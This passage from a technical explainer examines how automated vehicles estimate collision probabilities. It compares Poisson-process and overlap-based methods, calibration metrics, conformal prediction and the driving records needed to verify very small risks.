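*A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications* (Altendorfer and Wilkmann, 2017) shows that integrating P(t) over time gives the expected time that the two outlines spend overlapping. The result is in seconds, so it isn't a probability. For the truck, it is 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0004 seconds.

Dividing the expected time by the average duration of an overlap gives the expected number of collisions. When that number is small, it nearly equals the probability of a collision. This also explains the range from 0.01% to 0.4%.

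| Average length of an overlap | Collision probability over four seconds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds (one step) | 0.4% |
| 0.3 seconds | 0.13% |
| 1 second | 0.04% |
| 4 seconds (the whole period) | 0.01% |

Altendorfer and Wilkmann avoid guessing the length by counting only the moment when the other vehicle crosses the car's boundary. They multiply the probability density at the boundary by the other vehicle's inward speed, then add up the results over all inward speeds and all points on the boundary. This gives a collision rate per second, which they integrate over time to get the expected number of collisions.

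This number is an upper bound, because it counts a vehicle twice if its predicted path enters the car's outline, leaves and enters again. In their simulations, about 4.5 million of ten million trajectories reached the car, and only 8,772 of those entered its outline more than once.

They also criticise taking the maximum, which they call heuristic. The overlap probability counts only vehicles inside the outline at a given moment, so it leaves out those that have already passed through. In one of their examples, it peaked after the vehicles would first have touched, which is too late for a system meant to prevent the collision.

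A collision rate can be used in a Poisson process, a standard model for events that occur at random times. If λ(t) is the rate, the probability of at least one collision is

P = 1 − exp(−∫ λ(t) dt)

The model assumes that events in separate intervals are independent. When the rate accounts for the length of an overlap, this assumption is much weaker than assuming independence between time steps.

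*Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (Weiss and Behl, 2025) uses this formula but sets λ(t) to P(t) / (1 − P(t)). This ratio has no unit of time, so the result depends on the unit the software uses for time. For the four seconds beside the truck, the collision probability is 0.04% if time is in seconds and 33% if it is in milliseconds. Using seconds amounts to assuming that an average overlap lasts about one second. That may suit two racing cars side by side, but it would be too long for a head-on collision, so the probability would be too low.

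The same problem affects *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems*, which adds up the position distributions of all obstacles and integrates the total over the car's path and time. The paper calls the result an expected number of collisions, but an obstacle certain to be in the way for three seconds would count as three collisions. The paper does say that choosing an acceptable limit may require empirical data.

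### How the estimators compare with simulation

Weiss and Behl tested their method on 446 overtaking manoeuvres from a Formula One video game. They centred each prediction on the other car's recorded path and added an uncertainty that grew over six seconds. To get reference values, they simulated 2,000 trajectories per manoeuvre and checked each for a collision at 128 moments.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Computing time |
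|---|---|---|
| Poisson process (Weiss and Behl) | 0.065 | 1 ms |
| The same, with overlaps from Monte Carlo simulation | 0.058 | 8 ms |
| Sum over time, with simulated particles | 0.135 | 1.2 ms |
| Risk density | 0.285 | 0.5 ms |
| Sum bound that discounts later steps | 0.398 | 0.5 ms |
| Independent time steps | 0.450 | 0.4 ms |
| Maximum over time, with circles | 0.477 | 0.6 ms |
| Full Monte Carlo simulation | reference | 55.2 ms |

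An error of 0.450 means the estimate was wrong by 45 percentage points on average, so assuming independence made the results almost useless here. Taking the maximum did even worse, but that method also replaced the cars with circles, and the test does not separate the two effects. Replacing the paper's overlap calculation with a simulation reduced the error only from 0.065 to 0.058, so most of the remaining error probably comes from how the method combines the moments.

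These results provide little evidence about probabilities as small as 0.01%. At that probability, a simulation of 2,000 trajectories would produce an average of 0.2 collisions, and its smallest possible result above zero is 0.05%. The average error of even the best method is hundreds of times larger than 0.01%. The test does show that the Poisson method can distinguish a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre from a fairly safe one within a millisecond.

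Tolksdorf and colleagues compared their circle method with Monte Carlo simulation at single moments. The random variation in the Monte Carlo estimates became manageable above 10,000 samples, but the simulation then took about 23 times as long as their three-circle method. They then ran the same overtaking manoeuvre eight times with a planner that used 1,000 samples. The car took a different path each time, and in four runs the planner eventually could not find a plan that satisfied its limits.

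The planner's limit on the collision probability was 20%. With 1,000 samples, an estimate near this limit varies by about 1.3 percentage points either way, so the planner can accept a plan and reject it a moment later. With the three-circle method, the planner found a path in every run, and the same inputs always gave the same path.

Kern and Birkner measured average computation times of 13.5 milliseconds for a simulation with 10,000 samples, 0.6 milliseconds for several circles per vehicle, 0.045 milliseconds for their moving circle and 0.038 milliseconds for a single fixed circle. Estimating a probability of 0.01% to within about 10% would require around a million samples, which at the simulation's measured speed would take more than a second for one vehicle at one moment.

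### Adding up the road users

The software also has to combine the probabilities for different road users. One common method multiplies the chances of avoiding each one, which assumes that they move independently. With 20 road users at 0.01% each, the total collision probability is about 0.2%. If all 20 collisions would happen in exactly the same circumstances, for example because the car had misjudged its own position, the total would be only 0.01%. *CoSel* uses this multiplication and acknowledges that it is an approximation, because the movements of interacting road users are correlated.

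The patent's table avoids this problem if each road user has its own row, because penalties can be added correctly even when the events are correlated. A chance constraint on the total collision probability still requires the combined probability.

Averaging risk over road users can hide the danger to one of them. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the expected severity of a collision, sums it over the predicted time steps and divides by the number of road users. If a car with one pedestrian nearby then detects nine vehicles that pose no danger, the average falls to a tenth of its previous value, although the pedestrian is no safer. A planner that gives this average a fixed weight relative to travel time will therefore accept more risk to the pedestrian on a busy road.

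### What the probability is per

A probability such as 0.01% is incomplete without a unit of exposure, which could be a time step, a manoeuvre or a kilometre. The patent's figure is per manoeuvre. If a car made one such lane change every 10 kilometres, this probability would mean one collision with a truck every 100,000 kilometres.

The same figure would mean a far greater danger if it applied to each time step. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car takes 72 seconds to drive a kilometre, which is 720 steps of a tenth of a second. If each overlap lasted one step, a probability of 0.01% per step would mean a collision about every 14 kilometres. Even if each overlap lasted four seconds, there would be a collision about every 560 kilometres.

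Several of the planners set their limits per time step. Tolksdorf and colleagues' 2025 planner allows a collision probability of up to 20% at each of about ten future steps, so a plan that reached 20% at every step could have a total probability anywhere from 20% to 100%. Serfling and colleagues also set a limit per step. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* defends this approach because combining the steps tends to make the estimate overly conservative. But a limit per step doesn't show how risky the whole manoeuvre is, and a longer manoeuvre can carry more total risk without exceeding the limit at any step.

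Software can also estimate the probability for a whole plan directly. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method meant to predict the chance of a collision at some point in the planning period, rather than a separate value for each moment. This removes the need for a rule to combine those values, but the result applies only to a period of that length.

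Adding up the collision probabilities of successive plans doesn't give the risk of a journey. A car that makes a new four-second plan every tenth of a second evaluates the same future moment up to 40 times, so the sum would count the same danger repeatedly.

### How other drivers react

Most of these calculations first predict how other road users will move and then test the car's plan against that prediction, which assumes that nobody responds to what the car does. For the patent's lane change, this assumption matters most in the row for a vehicle approaching from behind.

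Suppose 1% of such lane changes would end in a collision if the driver behind did nothing, but in 97% of those cases the driver would brake in time. The true probability is then 0.03%, the same as in the patent. A prediction that ignored braking would give 1%. With a magnitude of 10,000, the penalty would be 100 instead of 3, and the car would never change lanes.

Assuming that drivers will react can make the estimate too low. Recorded traffic contains mostly drivers who braked, so a predictor trained on it may treat braking as what the vehicle was going to do anyway. If only 80% of drivers braked in time in heavy rain, the true probability would be 0.2%, above the 0.15% threshold at which the patent's decision changes.

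A reaction can also create a danger that the original prediction didn't include. A driver who would have stayed in lane might pull out to overtake when the car slows down, or swerve away from it towards a cyclist. A prediction that ignored the car's influence would leave out these movements and understate the risk.

A model can allow for reactions without predicting each one by making the uncertainty grow with time. Altendorfer and Wilkmann include random changes in motion because the other vehicle may keep going, accelerate or slow down, and the car's own driver may notice the danger and brake. *Risk-Based Filtering of Valuable Driving Situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* instead includes a rate at which road users avoid collisions and weights future collisions by time. If the rate is too high, the software will underestimate the risk of conflicts a few seconds away.

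The collision probability also depends on what the car is assumed to do later. *CoSel* plans two seconds ahead and checks for later conflicts by assuming that the car then continues straight at the same speed. In reality the car would replan before then and could brake, so some of the calculated collisions would never happen.

Simulations can hide errors of this kind if the simulated drivers don't react either. In the 2026 study by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the other vehicles follow fixed movements whatever the car does. In one example, the planner accounts for the risk to the other vehicles and assumes they can predict the car's path well. The car accelerates and merges into a narrow gap between two of them. On a real road, the driver behind might brake to make room or speed up to close the gap, but the simulation can't show how either response would change the risk.

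## Checking predicted probabilities against what happens

A collision probability depends on predictions of where other road users will be, and engineers can test those predictions. Collisions are rare, but drivers cut in, brake and turn all the time, so engineers can record thousands of predictions from a test car and compare each one with what the other driver did.

### Reliability diagrams

Suppose the software estimates the probability that the driver in the next lane will cut in within four seconds. It makes 1,000 of these estimates and, to keep the example simple, uses only three probabilities.

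| Stated probability | Predictions | Cut-ins | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 24 | 4% | 1 point |
| 20% | 300 | 75 | 25% | 5 points |
| 60% | 100 | 51 | 51% | 9 points |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the predicted probability. If the predictor is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the 20% point is above the diagonal, because cut-ins were more common than predicted, and the other two are below it. Real predictors output many probabilities, so engineers sort the predictions into bins and plot each bin's observed frequency against its average predicted probability.

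The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. In the example it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 3 percentage points, or 0.03. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also defines the maximum calibration error for high-risk uses. It is the largest gap in any bin, which is 9 percentage points in the example.

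Comparing only the overall averages would not have revealed a problem, because the average stated probability is 15% and the drivers cut in 150 times out of 1,000, which is also 15%.

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) used reliability diagrams to test predictors of the chance that a vehicle steered from camera images will stay safe. Uncorrected predictors were commonly too extreme, with estimates that were too low when below 50% and too high when above it.

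### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. *Trajectory Prediction in Dynamic Object Tracking* (2025) lists it among the measures of calibration. If the software gives a 20% probability that another driver will cut in, that prediction scores 0.64 if the driver cuts in and 0.04 if the driver doesn't.

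Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the software gave to what happened. If the software predicts a 20% chance that another driver will cut in, the log loss is 1.61 if the driver does and 0.22 if not. Expected log loss is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones.

These scores can detect a problem that the expected calibration error misses. Suppose a second predictor ignores the traffic and always gives a probability of 15%, the average rate.

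| Predictor | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three probabilities | 0.030 | 0.106 | 0.343 |
| Always 15% | 0 | 0.128 | 0.423 |

The second predictor is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish drivers who are about to cut in from those who aren't. Its Brier score and log loss are both worse than the first predictor's.

Such a predictor would be dangerous in the patent's lane change. Suppose that in 99 out of 100 lane changes no vehicle is close behind in the left-hand lane, and the chance of being hit from behind is 0.01%. In the other one, a vehicle is close behind and the chance is 2.01%. The average is 0.03%, the same as in the patent. Software that always predicts 0.03% is calibrated, and it gives this row a penalty of 3 every time. The car would therefore pull out in front of the close vehicle, even though the correct penalty there is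 201 and the score should be −176.

### How a good average hides a bad tail

Calibration errors in a risk table matter most when the probabilities are very small, which is where the usual measures are least sensitive. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, so the first bin runs from 0% to 6.7%, and all four of the patent's collision probabilities would fall into it. If the software's estimate were too low for trucks and too high for oncoming vehicles, the two errors could cancel within the bin.

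Even without cancellation, a serious error can look small. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1% and the software always states 0.01%.

| Measure | With the correct 1% | With 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| Log loss | 0.056 | 0.092 |

The stated probability is a hundred times too low, but the expected calibration error is only a third of the cut-in predictor's, and the Brier score barely changes. Log loss rises by 65% because it heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to an event that then happens. With a magnitude of 10,000, the error would reduce the risk penalty from 100 to 1.

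Weighting by the number of predictions also hides problems in rare situations. If 9,990 out of 10,000 predictions are perfectly calibrated and the other ten assign a 10% probability to something that happens 60% of the time, the expected calibration error is only 0.0005. The maximum calibration error is 0.5, but it is based on only ten predictions, so it could be partly due to chance.

### Testing the predicted spread

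Many trajectory predictors give a most likely position and a covariance matrix for the errors. To test the covariance, engineers measure each error in units of its predicted spread:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the true position, μ the predicted one and Σ the covariance matrix. If the errors along and across the road are uncorrelated, d² is the sum of the two errors, each divided by its standard deviation and then squared. For example, if the software predicts a standard deviation of 1 metre along the road and 0.3 metres across it, and the vehicle ends up 1.5 metres further along than predicted and 0.3 metres to one side, then d² = 1.5² + 1² = 3.25.

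If the errors follow the predicted Gaussian distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The probability that d² is at most c is then 1 − e^(−c/2), so about 80% of errors should have a d² below 3.25. One error is too little to test this, but over thousands of predictions, the share of errors with d² at most c should match the formula.

| Share of true positions | Correct spread | True spread twice the stated one | Mixed errors |
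|---|---|---|---|
| Within d = 1 | 39.3% | 11.8% | 57.8% |
| Within d = 2 | 86.5% | 39.3% | 91.4% |
| Within d = 3 | 98.9% | 67.5% | 95.6% |
| Average d² | 2 | 8 | 2 |

In the last column, the true variance is half the stated variance in nine out of ten cases and 5.5 times the stated variance in the tenth. The average d² is exactly right, but 4.4% of true positions lie beyond d = 3, four times the correct share, and about 1% lie beyond d = 5, where only about four in a million should. An engineer who looked only within d = 1 would conclude that the predictor was underconfident, because more true positions fall there than should.

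### Why training can give the wrong spread

Most of these predictors learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is log loss applied to a probability density. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ and an error of e, the loss is, apart from a constant,

loss = ln σ + e² / (2σ²)

The first term rewards a small spread σ, and the second penalises a spread that is too small for the error. For any one error, the loss is lowest when σ equals its size. With unlimited data this would lead to the correct spread, but a large neural network can learn its training examples almost perfectly. Its errors on them then shrink towards zero, and so does σ, as Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*. The errors are larger on new data, so the predictor is overconfident there.

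Suppose the typical error is 10 centimetres on the training data and 30 centimetres on the road, and the software has learned σ = 10 centimetres. At a gap of 37 centimetres, the Gaussian formula gives a collision probability of 0.01%, while the true probability is about 11%.

Training can also make the spread too large. The loss divides each squared error by σ², so an example with a large predicted spread has less influence on the predicted position. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found that a network can fit the easy examples first, assign a large spread to the hard ones and then largely stop learning from them. Their network had not learned a simple wave after ten million training updates, while ordinary squared-error training found the correct curve in 100,000. In a test of predicting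 how objects move, the network neglected the examples in which objects interacted, which were the most important to predict well. For a self-driving car, these might be the moments when another driver reacts to it.

Seitzer and colleagues reduce this effect by giving more weight to examples with a large predicted spread, but this doesn't necessarily cure overconfidence. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested a version of their loss and another modified loss on a statistical estimation problem unrelated to driving. The predictors stayed overconfident because they still learned their spread from errors on examples they had already used to learn the mean. Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see the neglect of hard examples in their tests, and found that many existing methods worked well once they readjusted the spread on data the network had not trained on.

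Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) also object in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* that the loss pushes d² towards zero, while a correct predictor should produce a wide range of values. This problem comes from how training goes in practice, since the loss is not lowest when d² is zero. If training could freely rescale all the covariances by one factor, the factor that minimizes the loss would make the average d² on the training data exactly 2. But the mixed errors in the table show that a correct average doesn't guarantee the correct distribution.

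### A test with pedestrians and a planner

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues therefore train on the whole distribution of d². Their loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the average distance between the chi-squared distribution and a smooth estimate of the distribution of d² across the pedestrians in a scene. The second is the error in the predicted position, which is needed because a predictor could match the chi-squared distribution with very poor positions if its predicted spread were large enough.

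Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested the new loss on ETH and UCY, two public sets of pedestrian recordings with four scenes (ETH, HOTEL, ZARA and UNIV). They trained four existing neural networks twice each, once with negative log-likelihood and once with the new loss, without changing each network's architecture. The networks saw 3.2 seconds of each path and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. To calculate calibration error, the researchers compared the share of true positions inside each predicted region with the share that should be there, and averaged the results over 100 confidence levels.

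They then placed a simulated robot among the pedestrians in the test recordings, in 44 to 108 runs per scene. Its planner allowed a collision probability of up to 20% and kept a fixed minimum distance from each predicted position. Each arrow in the table goes from the result for negative log-likelihood to the result for the new loss.

| Scene | Predictor | Position error (m) | Calibration error | Runs with a collision |
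|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | Plain LSTM | 2.71 → 1.52 | 0.119 → 0.049 | 16% → 9% |
| ETH | Social-LSTM | 2.26 → 1.58 | 0.091 → 0.088 | 9% → 16% |
| ETH | Social-STGCNN | 4.08 → 2.37 | 0.107 → 0.162 | 5% → 7% |
| ETH | DSTIGCN | 1.14 → 3.25 | 0.157 → 0.060 | 20% → 9% |
| HOTEL | Plain LSTM | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.106 → 0.072 | 9% → 11% |
| HOTEL | Social-LSTM | 0.34 → 0.30 | 0.113 → 0.102 | 5% → 9% |
| HOTEL | Social-STGCNN | 0.63 → 0.59 | 0.228 → 0.122 | 20% → 14% |
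| HOTEL | DSTIGCN | 0.23 → 0.27 | 0.073 → 0.067 | 6% → 9% |
| ZARA | Plain LSTM | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.185 → 0.047 | 18% → 11% |
| ZARA | Social-LSTM | 0.42 → 0.42 | 0.177 → 0.046 | 16% → 12% |
| ZARA | Social-STGCNN | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.084 → 0.046 | 22% → 20% |
| ZARA | DSTIGCN | 0.32 → 0.35 | 0.089 → 0.071 | 15% → 15% |
| UNIV | Plain LSTM | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.081 → 0.035 | 17% → 10% |
| UNIV | Social-LSTM | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.098 → 0.042 | 15% → 13% |
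| UNIV | Social-STGCNN | 0.72 → 0.66 | 0.132 → 0.056 | 29% → 15% |
| UNIV | DSTIGCN | 0.53 → 0.56 | 0.111 → 0.026 | 23% → 21% |

Calibration improved in 15 of the 16 pairs of predictor and dataset. Collisions became less frequent in ten pairs and more frequent in five, and their frequency did not change in one. The clearest improvement was for Social-STGCNN on UNIV, where the collision rate fell from 29% to 15%. On HOTEL, planning was slightly worse with three of the four predictors despite better calibration.

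Each comparison covers few runs. On UNIV, collisions fell from about 15 to 8 in 52 runs, and the three bad results on HOTEL were each one to three extra collisions in 64 runs. Over all the pairs, collisions fell from about 16% of runs to about 13%. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues observe that small gains in calibration did not noticeably improve planning, which fits most of the HOTEL results.

The results for DSTIGCN on ETH show why position error is a poor guide to safety. When the model was trained with the new loss instead of negative log-likelihood, its average position error rose from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, yet collisions fell from 20% to 9%. The regions that should have contained 99% of true positions contained about 95% with the new loss, compared with only about 62% with negative log-likelihood. The robot was safer with less accurate predictions that had a realistic spread than with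 more accurate ones whose spread was far too narrow, but with the new loss it also took more than twice as long to reach its goal.

The robot took longer in 13 of the 16 pairs, and more than a third longer in two of the ZARA pairs. Better calibration made the planner choose longer detours or wait for people to pass. Some of this caution was unavoidable if the original predictor had understated the risk.

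A model is also miscalibrated if its predicted spread is too large. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested a third version of Social-LSTM, trained with an existing loss that adds a direct penalty on d². Its calibration error averaged 0.248, compared with 0.120 for plain negative log-likelihood and 0.070 for the new loss. On ZARA, the regions it predicted would contain 39% of positions contained about 90%.

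The new loss helped less in the tails than on average. For Social-STGCNN on UNIV, about 9% of true positions still fell outside regions that should have missed only about 1%. A planner that relied on this predictor for a probability as small as 0.01% could be badly wrong.

The planner estimates the collision probability by multiplying the predicted density at the robot's position by a collision area of about 0.5 square metres. If the predicted standard deviation is above about 0.63 metres in every direction, this estimate stays below the 20% limit even when the robot is exactly where the pedestrian is expected to be. The limit then has no effect, and only the fixed distance and another term in the cost function keep the robot away. The experiment therefore tests how calibration affects this planner, and another planner could respond differently to the same predictions.

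### Correcting probabilities after training

Engineers can also correct the predictor's output without changing the predictor. They run it on data it did not train on, compare its predictions with what happened, and fit a correction.

Temperature scaling uses a single number, T. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it raises the odds to the power 1/T. With T = 2, a stated probability of 98%, or odds of 49 to 1, becomes odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%. A T above 1 moves probabilities closer to 50%, and a T below 1 moves them further away. The order of the predictions stays the same.

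Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling for neural networks in 2017, after finding that modern image classifiers were often overconfident. In one of their tests, it reduced the expected calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. The gain on driving data can be much smaller. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) cites a study by Ozkan and colleagues in which it reduced a driving predictor's error only from 0.043 to 0.038.

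The method can be risky for very small probabilities. If engineers choose T = 2 because it corrects predictions between 10% and 90%, they also raise a probability of 0.01% to about 1%, with little evidence that this hundredfold increase is right.

Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, replaces the stated probabilities with observed frequencies, adjusting them so that a higher stated probability never gets a lower corrected one. Suppose software states 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% equally often, and the events happen 4%, 12%, 8% and 30% of the time. The middle two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, giving corrected probabilities of 4%, 10%, 10% and 30%. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, isotonic regression was the most effective correction for a racing car, while a related method worked best for the other two systems.

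Isotonic regression also works poorly for low probabilities. If the correction data contain no collisions among the predictions with the lowest probabilities, it sets all of those probabilities to zero. A row of the risk table with one of these probabilities would then have a risk penalty of zero, however large its magnitude.

### The conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction corrects a region around the predicted position instead of a single probability. Suppose engineers have 19 prediction errors from data that the predictor did not train on, and want a region that contains the true position 90% of the time. They sort the errors by size and use the 18th smallest as the radius. If the next error comes from the same kind of data, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are sorted. The chance that it falls within that radius is therefore at least 18 in 20, or 90%.

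In general, with K errors and an allowed miss rate of δ, the radius is the error in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The guarantee is

P(new error ≤ radius) ≥ 1 − δ

It holds for any predictor and any distribution of errors. It assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new errors is equally likely. This is true, for example, if the errors are all independent samples from the same traffic.

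A planner that stays completely outside a 90% region has at most a 10% chance of hitting that road user at that moment. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would require a region with 99.99% coverage, for which the formula gives a finite radius only with at least 9,999 errors.

Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, apply the method to highway recordings. Their network predicts a distribution over acceleration and turning rate, and a model of the vehicle's motion turns samples from it into positions up to five seconds ahead. They also include the disagreement among several networks, or several randomised runs of the same network, because the spread predicted by a single network omits uncertainty about the model itself. They then use conformal prediction to adjust the resulting covariance at each future time, and report that this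 can bring average coverage to the desired level. Even with 95% coverage at each moment, fewer than 95% of trajectories may stay inside the predicted regions throughout. Over five moments, the share could be as low as 75% if every miss occurs on a different trajectory.

Even when the guarantee holds, the region may be too large to be useful. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 49,787 trajectories from nuScenes and a simple predictor that assumes each vehicle keeps its speed and heading. They calibrated on 1,000 trajectories, and the regions covered 90.1% of the rest on average, as guaranteed. But the region for six seconds ahead had a radius of 24 metres, which would cover every lane of most roads. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues likewise object that a correction after training does not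 improve the prediction itself.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. When Long and colleagues drew 1,000 sets, only 55.4% gave a radius that covered at least 90% of the remaining trajectories. This is a small problem here, because with 1,000 trajectories per set, coverage should typically vary by only about one percentage point. With 50 trajectories per set, it would vary by about four points. Stricter versions of the method, designed to reach 90% coverage in at least nine out of ten draws, increased the radius to between 24.8 and 26.8 metres.

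### Why the guarantee can fail in a given situation

Coverage can also differ between kinds of driving that are averaged together. If four out of five vehicles go straight and one turns, a region that contains 95% of the vehicles going straight and 70% of those turning has 90% coverage overall. A car waiting to cross a turning vehicle's path would be relying on 90% coverage when the true coverage is 70%.

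One remedy is to adapt the calibration to the situation, which is one of the aims of *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025). The simplest way is to calibrate separately for each kind of situation, but then the software has to recognise the situation correctly, and there is less data for each calibration. A finite set of groups also can't cover every combination of speed, weather and road layout.

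Calibration can fail when the mix of situations changes. When Long and colleagues calibrated their regions on vehicles driving straight and tested them on turning vehicles, coverage fell from the intended 90% to 66.9%. Moving from Boston to Singapore barely changed the errors. The radius needed for 90% coverage was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 metres in the other. But their predictor only extends each vehicle's current motion, so it had learned nothing from Boston. A trained network might have picked up local habits that don't apply in Singapore.

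Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained DSTIGCN on three scenes and tested it on a fourth to see how it performed in a new place. When trained with negative log-likelihood, it had an average calibration error of 0.196, compared with 0.109 when it was trained and tested on the same scene. With the new loss, the error was 0.152 in new scenes and 0.056 in the same scene. The new loss was therefore still better on average in new scenes, but by a smaller margin, and on ZARA it was worse than negative log-likelihood. A predictor can also become more accurate while its calibration gets worse. On ETH, the extra data from the other scenes reduced the new version's position error from 3.25 to 1.01 metres, while its calibration error rose from 0.060 to 0.183.

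A change in conditions can also make the regions too large. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty*, regions calibrated on nuScenes vehicles travelling below 5 metres per second contained 99.8% of the positions of faster vehicles, against a target of 90%. The paper reports this as a success because coverage never fell too low, but a planner using these regions would give fast vehicles more room than the target requires. In a separate test on unfamiliar pedestrian scenes, coverage averaged 90.9%, but only after recalibration on half of the test data from each scene, and a car that has just entered a new town would have no such data.

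Engineers can enlarge the regions in advance to allow for a change, but they must first state how large the change might be. For the turning vehicles, Long and colleagues restored coverage to between 90.5% and 96.9% with radii of 30 to 37 metres. The regions in *When Environments Shift* (2026) likewise keep their guarantee only while the difference between the old and new errors stays within an assumed limit.

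The car's own driving can cause the change. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that engineers usually train predictors on data collected with a planner that ignored uncertainty. A new planner that uses the calibrated regions may leave more room or wait longer, so other drivers behave differently from those in the data. The paper proposes driving with the new planner, collecting fresh data and recalibrating, then repeating these steps until the regions stop changing.

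### Deliberate interference

Someone can also change the data on purpose, by disturbing a sensor or moving in a way that misleads the predictor. If the interference makes the car detect an object that isn't there, the estimated collision probability rises and the car may brake or refuse to move. Braking hard for a false object creates a real risk of being hit from behind. In the patent's example, an increase from 0.03% to 0.15% in the estimated probability of a collision with a vehicle from behind would be enough to keep the car in its lane. If the interference hides a real object, the estimate falls and the car may drive into danger.

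Even ordinary image corruption has a large effect on calibration. In a separate test on image classification, Long and colleagues calibrated on clean images and added random noise to the test images. Coverage, which should have been 90%, was 87% with mild noise and 50% at the strongest level. Random noise doesn't target any particular weakness, so a disturbance designed to cause a specific mistake could do more damage with a smaller change.

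Calibration on normal traffic is little guide to errors caused by an attacker, because their frequency depends on what the attacker decides to do. Suppose an attacker makes 2% of predictions miss. Coverage is zero for the cars under attack but still 90% on the other 98% of predictions, so the overall average falls only to about 88%, which an engineer could easily mistake for normal variation. Cox's criticism of risk formulas that treat an attacker's choices as fixed probabilities applies here.

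## Verifying very small probabilities

A reliability diagram is useful only when the predicted event happens often enough to be counted. A few hundred predictions are enough to check a stated 20% chance of a cut-in, but if the chance of a collision is 0.01%, a few hundred lane changes will almost certainly include no collisions. Engineers then have to work out how much they can conclude from a record without collisions.

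### The rule of three

Suppose a car makes n lane changes and none ends in a collision. If every lane change has the same collision probability p and the outcomes are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

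p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. If p were any larger, the probability of at least one collision would have been more than 95%. The table applies the rule to the patent's collision rows and to the probabilities at which an error in a single row would change the decision.

| Bad event | Stated probability | Clean lane changes to support it | Break-even probability | Clean lane changes to exclude it |
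|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.01% | 30,000 | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| Oncoming vehicle | 0.01% | 30,000 | 0.07% | 4,300 |
| Vehicle from behind | 0.03% | 10,000 | 0.15% | 2,000 |
| Pedestrian | 0.001% | 300,000 | 0.013% | 23,000 |

Checking the decision therefore takes much less driving than checking the table's entries. For the pedestrian, 23,000 lane changes without incident are enough to rule out the break-even probability, while supporting the stated probability takes 300,000.

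These numbers are minimums, because a single collision raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, and supporting 0.01% then takes 47,000 lane changes. A car whose true probability is 0.01% has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 lane changes without a collision, and even a car ten times safer would have at least one collision in as many lane changes about a quarter of the time. A long enough record without collisions can also show that a stated probability is too high, but it can't give the true value. Estimating a probability of 0.01% to within about 10% takes around a million lane changes, the same as the number of samples a simulation would need.

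Each kind of situation needs its own count, because 30,000 clean lane changes on dry days are little evidence of how safely the cars change lanes in rain at night. The lane changes must also be independent, which is doubtful when every car runs the same software. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that a defective update or a power cut that disables traffic signals could cause many severe crashes at once. A clean record from before the power cut is almost no evidence of how the cars will behave during it.

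### Testing the patent's table against experience

The patent's four collision probabilities add up to 0.051%, or one collision in about 1,960 lane changes. Crash records count crashes per mile, so to compare them with this figure we have to assume how often a car makes such a lane change.

| Assumed frequency | Implied collisions per million miles |
|---|---|
| One every kilometre | 821 |
| One every 10 kilometres | 82 |
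| One every 100 kilometres | 8 |

Recorded rates are mostly far lower, even though they cover all driving. Waymo's Safety Impact page gives a US average of 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) counted 648 Waymo crashes, including very minor ones, in about 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million. The highest rates come from San Francisco, where *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found between 14.1 and 63.9 crashes per million miles across several groups of human-driven, supervised and driverless cars.

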